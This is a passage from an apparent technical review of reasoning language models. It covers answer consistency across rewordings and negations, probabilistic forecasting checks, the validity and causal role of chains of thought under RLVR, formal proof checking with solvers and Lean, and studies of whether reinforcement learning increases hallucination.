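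More thinking helps most on these same tasks. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its family score on mathematics and symbol manipulation from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The benefit also differs between models (last column of the table). With more thinking, Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly doubled its overall score, while Gemini 4 Neon did no better. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no thinking, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort, so most of its gain came from roughly the first thousand tokens of thinking.

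Kelly and colleagues compared one finished model at different settings, rather than a model before and after reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether the training made answers more or less consistent. The results do suggest that a model using the long reasoning that such training encourages can catch mistakes it would leave in a quick answer.

### Rewording the question

In 2024, Mirzadeh and others published GSM-Symbolic, which varies the surface details of questions to examine the limits of mathematical reasoning in language models. Kelly and colleagues cite it as a benchmark that checks whether models can generalize or have memorized particular phrasings. Later benchmarks of this type have mostly altered harder problems, such as competition mathematics.

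The wording of a prompt can matter even when repeating it makes no difference. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) scored small language models in a deterministic set-up, where the same prompt always produces the same answers, and varied the instructions and the order of the multiple-choice options. A single version of the prompt was a poor guide to which questions are hard for a model. For every model, at most 65% of the variation between questions would have reappeared under a different version.

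Adding solved examples to the prompt could reverse the ranking of two models. On one multiple-choice test, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. These models are much weaker than current reasoning models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Checking whether it does requires a benchmark that uses more than one wording.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, changed the logical form of questions while keeping track of the right answer. Each of their 350 families has a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives a rule (if it is raining, then the ground is wet) and a fact (it is raining), then asks whether the ground is wet. A reformulation might replace the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining),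 ask the question with a double negative, or add a single "not" so that the right answer becomes no. A passive-voice version is a control that changes the wording but not the logic. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly.

| Model | Base question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
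| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini, a dedicated reasoning model | 98.6% | 96.9% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its passive version correctly in 98.7% of cases, but both the base question and its contrapositive correctly in only 72.4%. The model therefore handled changes in wording much better than changes in logical form. Some of that gap reflects difficulty, because the contrapositive requires an extra inference that the original rule doesn't. An error there doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge it had.

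GPT-5.4's score stayed at 86.6% only because two large changes cancelled out. High reasoning effort raised its consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94% but lowered it on quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and these were its only errors. It gave this answer to 38 of the 50 double-negation versions but only 24 of the base questions. It therefore contradicted itself in at least 14 families, answering the base question correctly but calling the equivalent double-negation version unanswerable.

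Gu and Chen also added an instruction to the prompt telling the models to think step by step. This changed consistency by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini and not at all for GPT-5.4, whereas the built-in reasoning mode had raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency by 25 points. Writing out steps therefore doesn't fully explain the reasoning mode's effect. Reinforcement learning may contribute, and so may working on the problem for longer. Gu and Chen leave the role of reinforcement learning open.

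Thomas (2026), in *ChaosBench-Logic v2*, reports much lower scores in a technical field. The benchmark has 40,886 true-or-false questions about dynamical systems (mathematical models of things that change over time). Thomas scores answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. Ten models averaged 0.25 on reworded questions and only 0.32 on plain questions about single properties, so most of the low score on reworded questions probably reflects facts that the models get wrong in any wording. Thomas instead takes that score as a sign that models know the facts but can't retrieve them reliably when the wording changes.

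GPT-5.2, run as a reasoning model, had an overall MCC of 0.509, compared with 0.601 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without extended reasoning. But Thomas limited GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens per question, including its internal reasoning, so it may not have had room to reason fully.

### Claims and their negations

Accuracy limits how often a model can contradict itself, but a wide range remains. Suppose a model is right about 90% of a set of claims and about 90% of their negations. It contradicts itself on a pair when it says yes to both or no to both, which happens when exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If w is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong, the share of contradictory pairs is

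10% + 10% − 2w

The share of pairs with both answers wrong, w, can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If mistakes never occur together in a pair, w is 0 and the model contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs. If they always occur together, w is 10% and the model never contradicts itself, but it is consistently wrong about 10% of the claims. If the mistakes are independent, w is 1% and the contradiction rate is 18%. A benchmark that reports only the two accuracies cannot distinguish these cases.

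Researchers report a violation rate, the share of tested question sets whose answers break a logical rule. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) sets out such rules for yes-or-no judgments about facts. The answer to "not p" must be the opposite of the answer to p. The answer to "p and q" must be yes exactly when the answers to p and q are both yes, and the answer to "p or q" must be yes exactly when at least one of them is. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) recounts that, in the 2024 paper's experiments, Llama-2 70B agreed both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not.

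Another test is whether a model accepts what follows from a chain of claims. If it accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal, it should accept that a golden retriever is a mammal. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) includes this rule, called transitivity, in its consistency tests, along with negation and mutual exclusivity (a thing can't be in two incompatible categories at once). It gives each rule an informativeness score, 1.0 for negation and 0.193 for transitivity.

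Counting combinations of answers gives the same scores. Two yes-or-no answers have four combinations, two of which break the negation rule, so a model that answers at random breaks it half the time. Three answers have eight combinations, and only one of them (yes, yes, no) breaks transitivity, so random answers break that rule one time in eight. The informativeness score is −log₂ of the probability that random answers satisfy the rule, which is 1/2 for negation and 7/8 for transitivity. A violation rate of 10% would be quite good for negation but barely better than chance for transitivity.

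### Contradictions over a conversation

The original version of the dynamical-systems benchmark, described in *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, January 2026), tests longer chains of implications. In one, having a strange attractor (a fractal shape that the system settles onto) implies being chaotic, which in turn implies being sensitive to small changes in the starting conditions. The implications run only one way, so a model that infers chaos from sensitivity alone makes a mistake. Some questions come in dialogues of three to six turns, and a dialogue counts as correct only if every answer in it is right.

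Without step-by-step prompting, the four models answered 92% to 94% of single questions correctly but got only 67% to 76% of dialogues entirely right. Thomas attributes the drop to models losing track of their earlier commitments. The accumulation of ordinary errors over several turns explains it about as well. With 92% accuracy per turn and independent errors, a model would get 78% of three-turn dialogues and 61% of six-turn dialogues entirely right. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 49 dialogues, so the models differ by only a few dialogues.

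Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4's score from 69.4% of dialogues to 53.1%. GPT-4 is an old model that, unlike reasoning models, was not trained to use long chains of thought. Reasoning modes have improved the results of most of the newer models above.

Reasoning models appear to be better at noticing contradictions in a prompt. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on prompts containing contradictory statements. The five small instruction-tuned models, which were trained to follow instructions without long reasoning, detected none of the contradictions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B detected 90% when the contradiction came at the end of the prompt, but only 55% when it came at the beginning. One reasoning-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 detected at most 10%, so training for reasoning does not guarantee this skill. The DeepSeek model learned to reason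 by imitating a stronger model, so a model can gain the skill without itself undergoing reinforcement learning on reasoning. Noticing a contradiction in a prompt is also a different skill from giving consistent answers.

### Probabilities that must fit together

When a model gives probabilities instead of yes or no, its answers can also be checked against the rules of probability. This is useful for forecasts, because their consistency can be tested years before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) set out ten such rules and tested several models on them. For each rule, they used 200 sets of questions from prediction markets and 300 from news articles. The table shows how often OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini violated five of the rules. F(P) is the probability the model gives to event P.

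| Check | Rule | Violations, market questions | Violations, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if Q rewords P | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | 27% | 18% |
| And–or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 41% | 66% |

Forecasts are never exactly consistent, so Paleka and colleagues needed a threshold. They measure a violation by how much money a bettor could be sure of making against the forecaster. If a model gives 60% to each of two parties in an election that only one can win, someone can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues use a version of this idea in which prices move as people bet. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability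 q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is 0 when p + q = 1. It is about 0.01 when the two probabilities are 50% and 60%, which is the threshold for a violation. The same gap gives a larger V near certainty. For example, probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but V is 0.057.

o1-mini broke the paraphrase rule almost as often as the negation rule. This suggests that its forecasts shift whenever the question changes at all, and that this is a bigger problem than handling the word "not". It broke the consequence rule less often, which fits this explanation because random shifts violate an inequality only when they go in the wrong direction. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent models tended to be better forecasters, though they caution that stronger models may simply be better at both. On market questions, the correlation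 between violations of the conditional rule and the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.92. These figures date from 2024, and o1-mini is far behind current reasoning models.

### Why consistent answers can be wrong

A set of false answers can satisfy every consistency rule, because the rules only concern how answers relate to each other. For example, a model might say on every run that Apollo 11 lifted off on 17 July and splashed down on 25 July, and count eight days between the two in either direction, even though both dates are one day late.

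Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, along with a third that averages over possible evidence. By the same arithmetic, it passes four more of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, which may partly explain why that check tracked forecasting skill so well.

They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them more consistent. Their method generates related questions, collects the model's forecasts for them and moves those forecasts to the nearest probabilities that are consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted rules less often, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on the other rules.

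Thomas ran a similar experiment in *ChaosBench-Logic v2* with facts instead of forecasts. He gave a solver 78 rules about dynamical systems and had it change as few of a model's answers as possible to satisfy them all. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* traces this approach to BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stored a model's answers and flipped those that clashed with the rest. For the small model LLaMA 3.1-8B, the solver changed 11.2% of the answers to simple questions and raised the MCC from 0.22 to 0.33. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing every contradiction lowered the MCC by only 0.006.

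Thomas then used LLaMA's repaired answers to settle the questions that require several steps of inference, and the MCC on those questions dropped by 0.20. A solver that sees only the rules can easily change a correct answer to a wrong one. For example, if a model says correctly that a system is chaotic and wrongly that it is not deterministic, the solver can restore consistency by changing either answer. If it changes the first, both answers will be wrong.

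## Whether the written reasoning is valid and supports the answer

A correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. One problem in the 2024 AIME concerns rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola. The task is to find the largest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD in every such rhombus. The correct answer is 480. In one response that Wen and colleagues examined, the base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, for which BD² is 960. It also put a corner √2 times too far from the centre for the diagonal it had assumed, which halved the result to 480. The two mistakes cancelled, so an outcome reward would give this response full marks.

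The opposite can also happen, as when a model correctly works out 8 days for Apollo 11 and then answers 9.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes validity (whether the steps form a sound argument) from faithfulness (whether they reflect what the model relied on). Researchers can measure validity by passing each step to a checker and calculating the share it accepts. They can test whether the reasoning causally affects the answer by removing or changing part of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might write a valid proof after reaching the answer by other means, or its answer might depend heavily on a false step.

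### Cutting the reasoning short

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures the causal role of reasoning before and after RLVR. The researchers cut a chain of thought after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability of the answer it gave with the full chain. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

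The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer's probability is 95% after the full chain. If the probability was already 90% from the start, CIR is below 0.01 (using base-2 logarithms). If it was 10% for the first half of the chain and then jumped to 95%, CIR is about 0.31.

A low CIR does not always mean that the answer depended less on the reasoning. For example, CIR is only about 0.06 if the jump comes a tenth of the way through the chain and the model spends the rest checking its work.

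The other metric, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get an answer from the chain alone. The researchers delete the final answer from the chain and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. SR doesn't test whether the steps are valid, and its formula doesn't compare either result with the model's own answer, so a chain that works out 8 can score 1 even if the model then answers 9.

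The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, each a type of puzzle or problem with an automatic checker. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17, so RLVR doesn't reliably improve these properties, but it doesn't usually harm them either. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B also left many tasks with low scores.

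One likely reason is that the models didn't need written reasoning for some of the tasks. The researchers trained another set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ones that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. When reasoning isn't needed, it can almost disappear during training. After training on the number puzzle futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B's entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

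Both metrics reliably rose on tasks where accuracy went up by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

These metrics miss invalid reasoning that a reader can still follow to the right answer, as in one sample from the MATH run. The problem is to find the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|. The trained model describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gets 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, whose area also happens to be 4.5.

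### Example chains and extra rewards

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model before RLVR on a few reasoning chains from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, for eight tasks where CIR and SR were near zero.

| Example chains | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
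| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. RLVR seems to preserve and build on good reasoning habits that the model already has before training. In the main experiment too, tasks with a high SR before training tended to have a high SR afterwards (correlation 0.62).

The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward, with the same weight as answer correctness. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. The chains contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations, but the steps weren't necessarily right. In one sample, a model trained with the SR reward was asked how many swaps would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. Its chain counted ten swaps for each of two possible patterns and then gave −1 as the answer, although three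 swaps are enough for the string it quoted.

### The argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

According to the theorem of Wen and colleagues, outcome rewards favour sound reasoning. The finding that a base model catches up with its RLVR-trained version when both get enough tries seems to count against this, but the base model may reach some of its correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

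Wen and colleagues count a try as a success only if the answer is correct and the reasoning is sound. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B scores well above its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of tries. The 2025 result is especially strong evidence because the base model's training data predates the exam.

An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the reasoning chains because there were too many for people to read. It checked each chain three times, and the trained model still scored highly when all three checks had to pass. One model can miss the same errors each time it checks, but Wen and colleagues also read many of the hardest cases. The trained model's advantage over the base model was less clear on easier mathematics sets, where the base model soon finds a sound solution, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

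The argument depends on sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than unsound reasoning (α > β in the theorem). Suppose a model works through a problem in 30% of its rollouts and gets the right answer in only 80% of those, because long working sometimes contains mistakes. In the other 70% of rollouts, it takes a shortcut, such as guessing from a familiar pattern. The average GRPO advantage of each approach then depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer.

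| Shortcut succeeds | Advantage of working it out | Advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | +0.87 | −0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 95% of the time | −0.36 | +0.15 |

Training pushes the model away from working the problem out if the shortcut succeeds more often, and doesn't push it toward either method if both succeed equally often.

The theorem's condition can hold even in the last row. Wen and colleagues call a chain sound only if it is completely correct, so working that goes wrong counts as unsound. On that definition α is 1, β is 0.875, and sound chains have a positive average advantage. But the model can't produce only the working that will succeed. It has to start working first, and training makes that less likely. In a simple model where training separately adjusts the log-odds of working the problem out and of avoiding a slip, a small update lowers the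 overall share of sound chains. So the theorem is correct about the sign of the average advantage, but its conclusion that sound reasoning must become more common doesn't always follow.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shortcuts rarely work on AIME problems, so sound reasoning earns more reward. On the ReasoningGym tasks with low scores, answering immediately works at least as well as reasoning, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to rely on its chain of thought. The improvement on the hardest MATH problems fits Wen and colleagues' account. The studies also measure different things, since a judge can find a chain sound even if the model didn't use it, and CIR can be high for a chain that is false.

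Studies disagree more about how quickly RLVR removes flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues saw it decline steadily, but *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of correct responses from various models, and that share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose. Using Qwen3-32B to find these responses and penalizing them like wrong answers slowed improvement at first but led to higher final performance. Flawed solutions may help early in training, before the model can produce fully correct ones. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), RLVR reduced the errors that a language-model judge found in individual steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper cautions that steps can fit together locally without forming a valid solution.

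### Rewarding steps that a solver can check

A more direct approach is to reward the steps themselves. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared mixtures of step and answer rewards on small models. A reward with 90% of its weight on the steps produced the highest share of valid chains, 60%, but the test had only 45 questions. Formal logic offers a stricter check, because a program can determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

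Zhang, Mao and colleagues introduced PROOF-R1 for logic puzzles in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026). The model first thinks freely, then writes a list of steps in formal logic. Each step has a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on and the rule it uses.

Suppose the premises are that all managers have access to a system and that Alex is not a manager, and a step draws the conclusion that Alex has no access. The checker combines the premises with the opposite of the conclusion, that Alex does have access, and runs an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Here they can, since Alex might have access for some other reason, so the step is invalid. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the conclusion follows. Later steps can build only on conclusions that have passed this check.

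A step scores 0 if its format is wrong and 0.1 if the format is right but the conclusion doesn't follow. It scores 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step names the wrong rule or only repeats something, and 1 if it passes every check. Training subtracts from each step's score the recent average for steps that use the same rule, then multiplies the result by three. It then adds the usual advantage for the final answer, but only to steps that the answer depends on.

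In the earlier group of eight rollouts, GRPO gave +1.29 to every step of a correct response. Under PROOF-R1, if the average for the rule is 0.6, an invalid step that the correct answer depends on gets 3 × (0.1 − 0.6) + 1.29 = −0.21. A fully valid one gets 3 × (1 − 0.6) + 1.29 = +2.49. However, the checker doesn't test whether the premises are true, so it wouldn't catch a false launch date among them.

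Zhang and colleagues trained the models on ProverQA, a set of logic problems, and also tested Qwen3-8B on two other sets. The table compares each model before and after training.

| Model and test | Answers correct | Steps that follow | Steps that also pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProverQA | 46.3% → 54.0% | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8% → 89.3% | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
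| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% | 38.9% → 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% | 51.8% → 85.5% |

The gains in the last column come partly from better labelling. For Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, the share of steps that pass the rule check rose from 18.9% to 41.2%, but the share that follow logically rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%. The model mostly learned to name its rules correctly and to build on steps whose rules were also named correctly. Ordinary GRPO lowered the share that pass the rule check to 12.5% and left the share that follow logically almost unchanged, at 68.1%.

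The solver checks only the final list of steps, not the free-form reasoning before it. A high score is good evidence that the model can write a valid proof of its answer, but not that it found the answer through those steps.

### Proving a statement or its negation

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof language Lean for questions whose answer is true, false or unknown. In three separate arguments, the model tries to prove the statement, tries to prove its negation, and considers whether the premises leave the question open. The first two arguments each come with a Lean proof.

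In one example, the model has to decide whether Elian has bad taste. The premises imply that he doesn't lack refinement, so he must have good taste, and they rule out having both good and bad taste. Lean accepts a proof that he doesn't have bad taste, so the answer is "false". When Lean doesn't accept a proof, it returns an error message or a list of what remains to be proved. Two failed proofs don't establish "unknown", because the model may have missed a proof.

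The whole response earns a reward for the correct answer and the right format. Each argument also earns its own reward for reaching the right verdict and for agreement between its verdict, its proof and the final answer. The first two arguments can also earn a reward for an accepted proof. GRPO applies each argument's reward only to that argument's tokens. The agreement term penalizes a response whose final answer doesn't match what it proved. At test time, the model can use Lean's messages to repair a failed proof up to three times.

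Across six benchmarks, VeriLogic raised average accuracy from 90.0% to 96.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 76.7% to 90.4% for Qwen3-4B, and from 56.5% to 67.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline models already had the problem in Lean. Experiments with Qwen3-8B separate the effects of the method's parts.

| Set-up for Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.0% |
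| Translated, GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, ordinary GRPO | 92.7% |
| Translated, separate rewards for each argument | 93.7% |
| Full method, including repairs | 96.5% |

The translation helped more than any form of training. Separate rewards added one point to ordinary GRPO, and GRPO was less than a point better than training on random numbers. The repairs raised the share of accepted proofs from 42.3% to 76.4%. Accuracy is much higher than that, so the model probably gets many answers right without an accepted proof.

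The written reasoning seems to affect the answers. When the trained Qwen3-8B had to answer without it, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 73.6%. These results may not carry over to problems that are harder to translate into Lean, because Chen and colleagues kept only problems whose Lean version passed a check, and true-or-false problems also needed an accepted proof.

### When the translation is wrong

A formal checker can only check the formal version of an argument. PROOF-R1 largely avoids the problem of translating the question, because its benchmarks supply the premises in formal logic as well as in English. Its guarantee that verified steps support the answer still holds only if those formulas are faithful to the English and don't contradict each other. If they do, the solver can return "unsatisfiable" for any conclusion, and an absurd step will pass the check.

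Automatic translation often introduces faults of this kind. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviewed 145 rejected Lean translations from seven systems and classified 132 as translation errors. Some had become true by definition, and others had assumptions that could never hold. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a translation with contradictory assumptions that only a dedicated check for contradictions caught. Automatic checks also raise false alarms. On one dataset they flagged 373 translations, and reviewers found translation defects in 184 but nothing wrong with 149.

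Wrong steps are especially difficult to translate, because the translation system may correct them. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system that helps students with proofs by translating their steps into Lean. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In a typical case, a student left out a matrix transpose and the system put it back. A checker would then accept a step it should have rejected, and reinforcement learning based on that checker would reward the mistake.

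The same can happen to an entire proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that a system told to turn a written proof into working Lean code can succeed by proving the theorem in a different way. In that case, Lean's acceptance of the code is no evidence that the original proof was right. This matters less when the Lean code is itself offered as the proof, because people then only need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

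One partial safeguard against mistranslation is to translate a statement into formal logic, back into English and into formal logic again, then check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But if the first translation corrects a mistake in the original statement, the two formal versions can still be equivalent, so the test can miss the change. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for such corrections directly by putting errors into correct statements and checking whether the errors remain after translation.

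## Whether reinforcement learning makes models state more falsehoods

Two results from early 2025 seemed to contradict each other. In January, DeepSeek-AI reported that R1 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than the company's non-reasoning model. In April, OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that both models hallucinated more often than the older o1, most clearly on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

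| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It attributed o3's results to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more false ones, but said the cause needed more research.

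The figures fit this explanation. On PersonQA the right and wrong answers don't add up to 100%, so both rates are probably shares of all questions, with the rest left unanswered. If so, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. Of the 29 extra points, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong. o3 also got a larger share of its answers wrong (36%, against 25% for o1), but that could be simply because o1 declined the hardest questions.

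The contradiction with R1 also mostly disappears, because both o3 and R1 gave more correct answers than the earlier models, and DeepSeek-AI's figure doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones. The system card doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, since OpenAI trained all three of its models with it.

### Two studies that disagree about the same model

Li and Ng compared six pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model. They used TruthfulQA, a Chinese test called HalluQA that they scored in a similar way, and HaluEval, which gives a question with two candidate answers and asks which is right. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three. But only two of the six reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled from R1.

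Some of the distilled models scored too low for false beliefs to be the explanation. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B chose the right answer on HaluEval only 11.6% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. A model would have to know the right answer to avoid it that reliably. Many responses probably didn't give a usable answer in the required format and were counted as hallucinations.

Yao and colleagues tested reasoning models from each training route separately on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a much easier set of general-knowledge questions, and measured the share of correct answers. The table shows eight of their twelve comparisons.

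| Training route | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
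| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Models trained with both stages improved on both tests, while the other two training routes mostly lowered accuracy. This explains part of the conflict with Li and Ng, because most of their reasoning models were distilled, and distilled models did badly in both studies.

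Differences in training route can't explain the rest of the disagreement, because both studies compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1. Yao and colleagues found that R1 was more accurate than V3. Li and Ng found that it was less truthful, with its score falling from 53.0% to 45.2% on TruthfulQA, from 70.6% to 51.8% on HaluEval and from 59.1% to 51.1% on HalluQA. The difference must come from the tests or from how the researchers ran them. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly test recall, and a long chain of thought gives a model more chances to recall a fact. It also gives the model more chances to reason its way into accepting a plausible falsehood, which TruthfulQA and HaluEval present.

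Li and Ng's error analysis is consistent with this. They read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 had been right, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. The next most common problem was sound reasoning followed by an answer that didn't match it. But they only looked at questions where R1 did worse, so the sample can't show how often R1's reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

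Yao and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence about training than the table suggests. They trained no models. The Qwen3-32B row compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off, which measures the benefit of thinking rather than of training. The table compares R1 with a version of V3 that R1 didn't start from, because the base model was too expensive to run. GLM-4-Z1-32B is the only model with both a cold start and reinforcement learning that they compared with a base model, and its gains were small. Commercial models with a cold start also usually go through other stages, and R1's later fine-tuning or its training on human preferences might have protected its factual accuracy.

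Skipping the cold start does not always make models state many more falsehoods. In the CARE-RFT experiments, small base models trained by reinforcement learning alone gave many more false answers on TruthfulQA when there was no KL penalty, but hardly any more when there was one.

### Repeated flaws and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues checked the wrong answers for two kinds of failure. One is flaw repetition, in which a model keeps making essentially the same attempt in different words, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one invented quotation over and over and never gave an answer.

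In a think–answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the chain of thought reached. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning but then answered Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as correct, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the jazz band, so both answers were false.

A language model judged how common these failures were in one model from each route. The percentages are shares of wrong answers on TriviaQA.

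| Model | Training route | Flaw repetition | Think–answer mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 17.9% | 1.7% |

These two failures are too rare to explain the whole drop in accuracy, which was 20.1 percentage points. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and the two failures account for 19% of those errors, or about 12.5% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, more than a third of the drop would remain. Some of the repetition also isn't hallucination in the ordinary sense, because output that loops until it is cut off contains no false statement.

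Yao and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea that training overwrote the facts by measuring how far each model's weights had moved from those of its base model. GLM-4-Z1-32B had moved the most, nearly 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero, which had moved the least, yet DeepMath-Zero was the one that lost accuracy. Weights in different model families aren't directly comparable, and a small change in the wrong place could still do damage. But the result fits the idea that DeepMath-Zero still holds many of the facts and has become worse at retrieving them.

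### Training that improves recall

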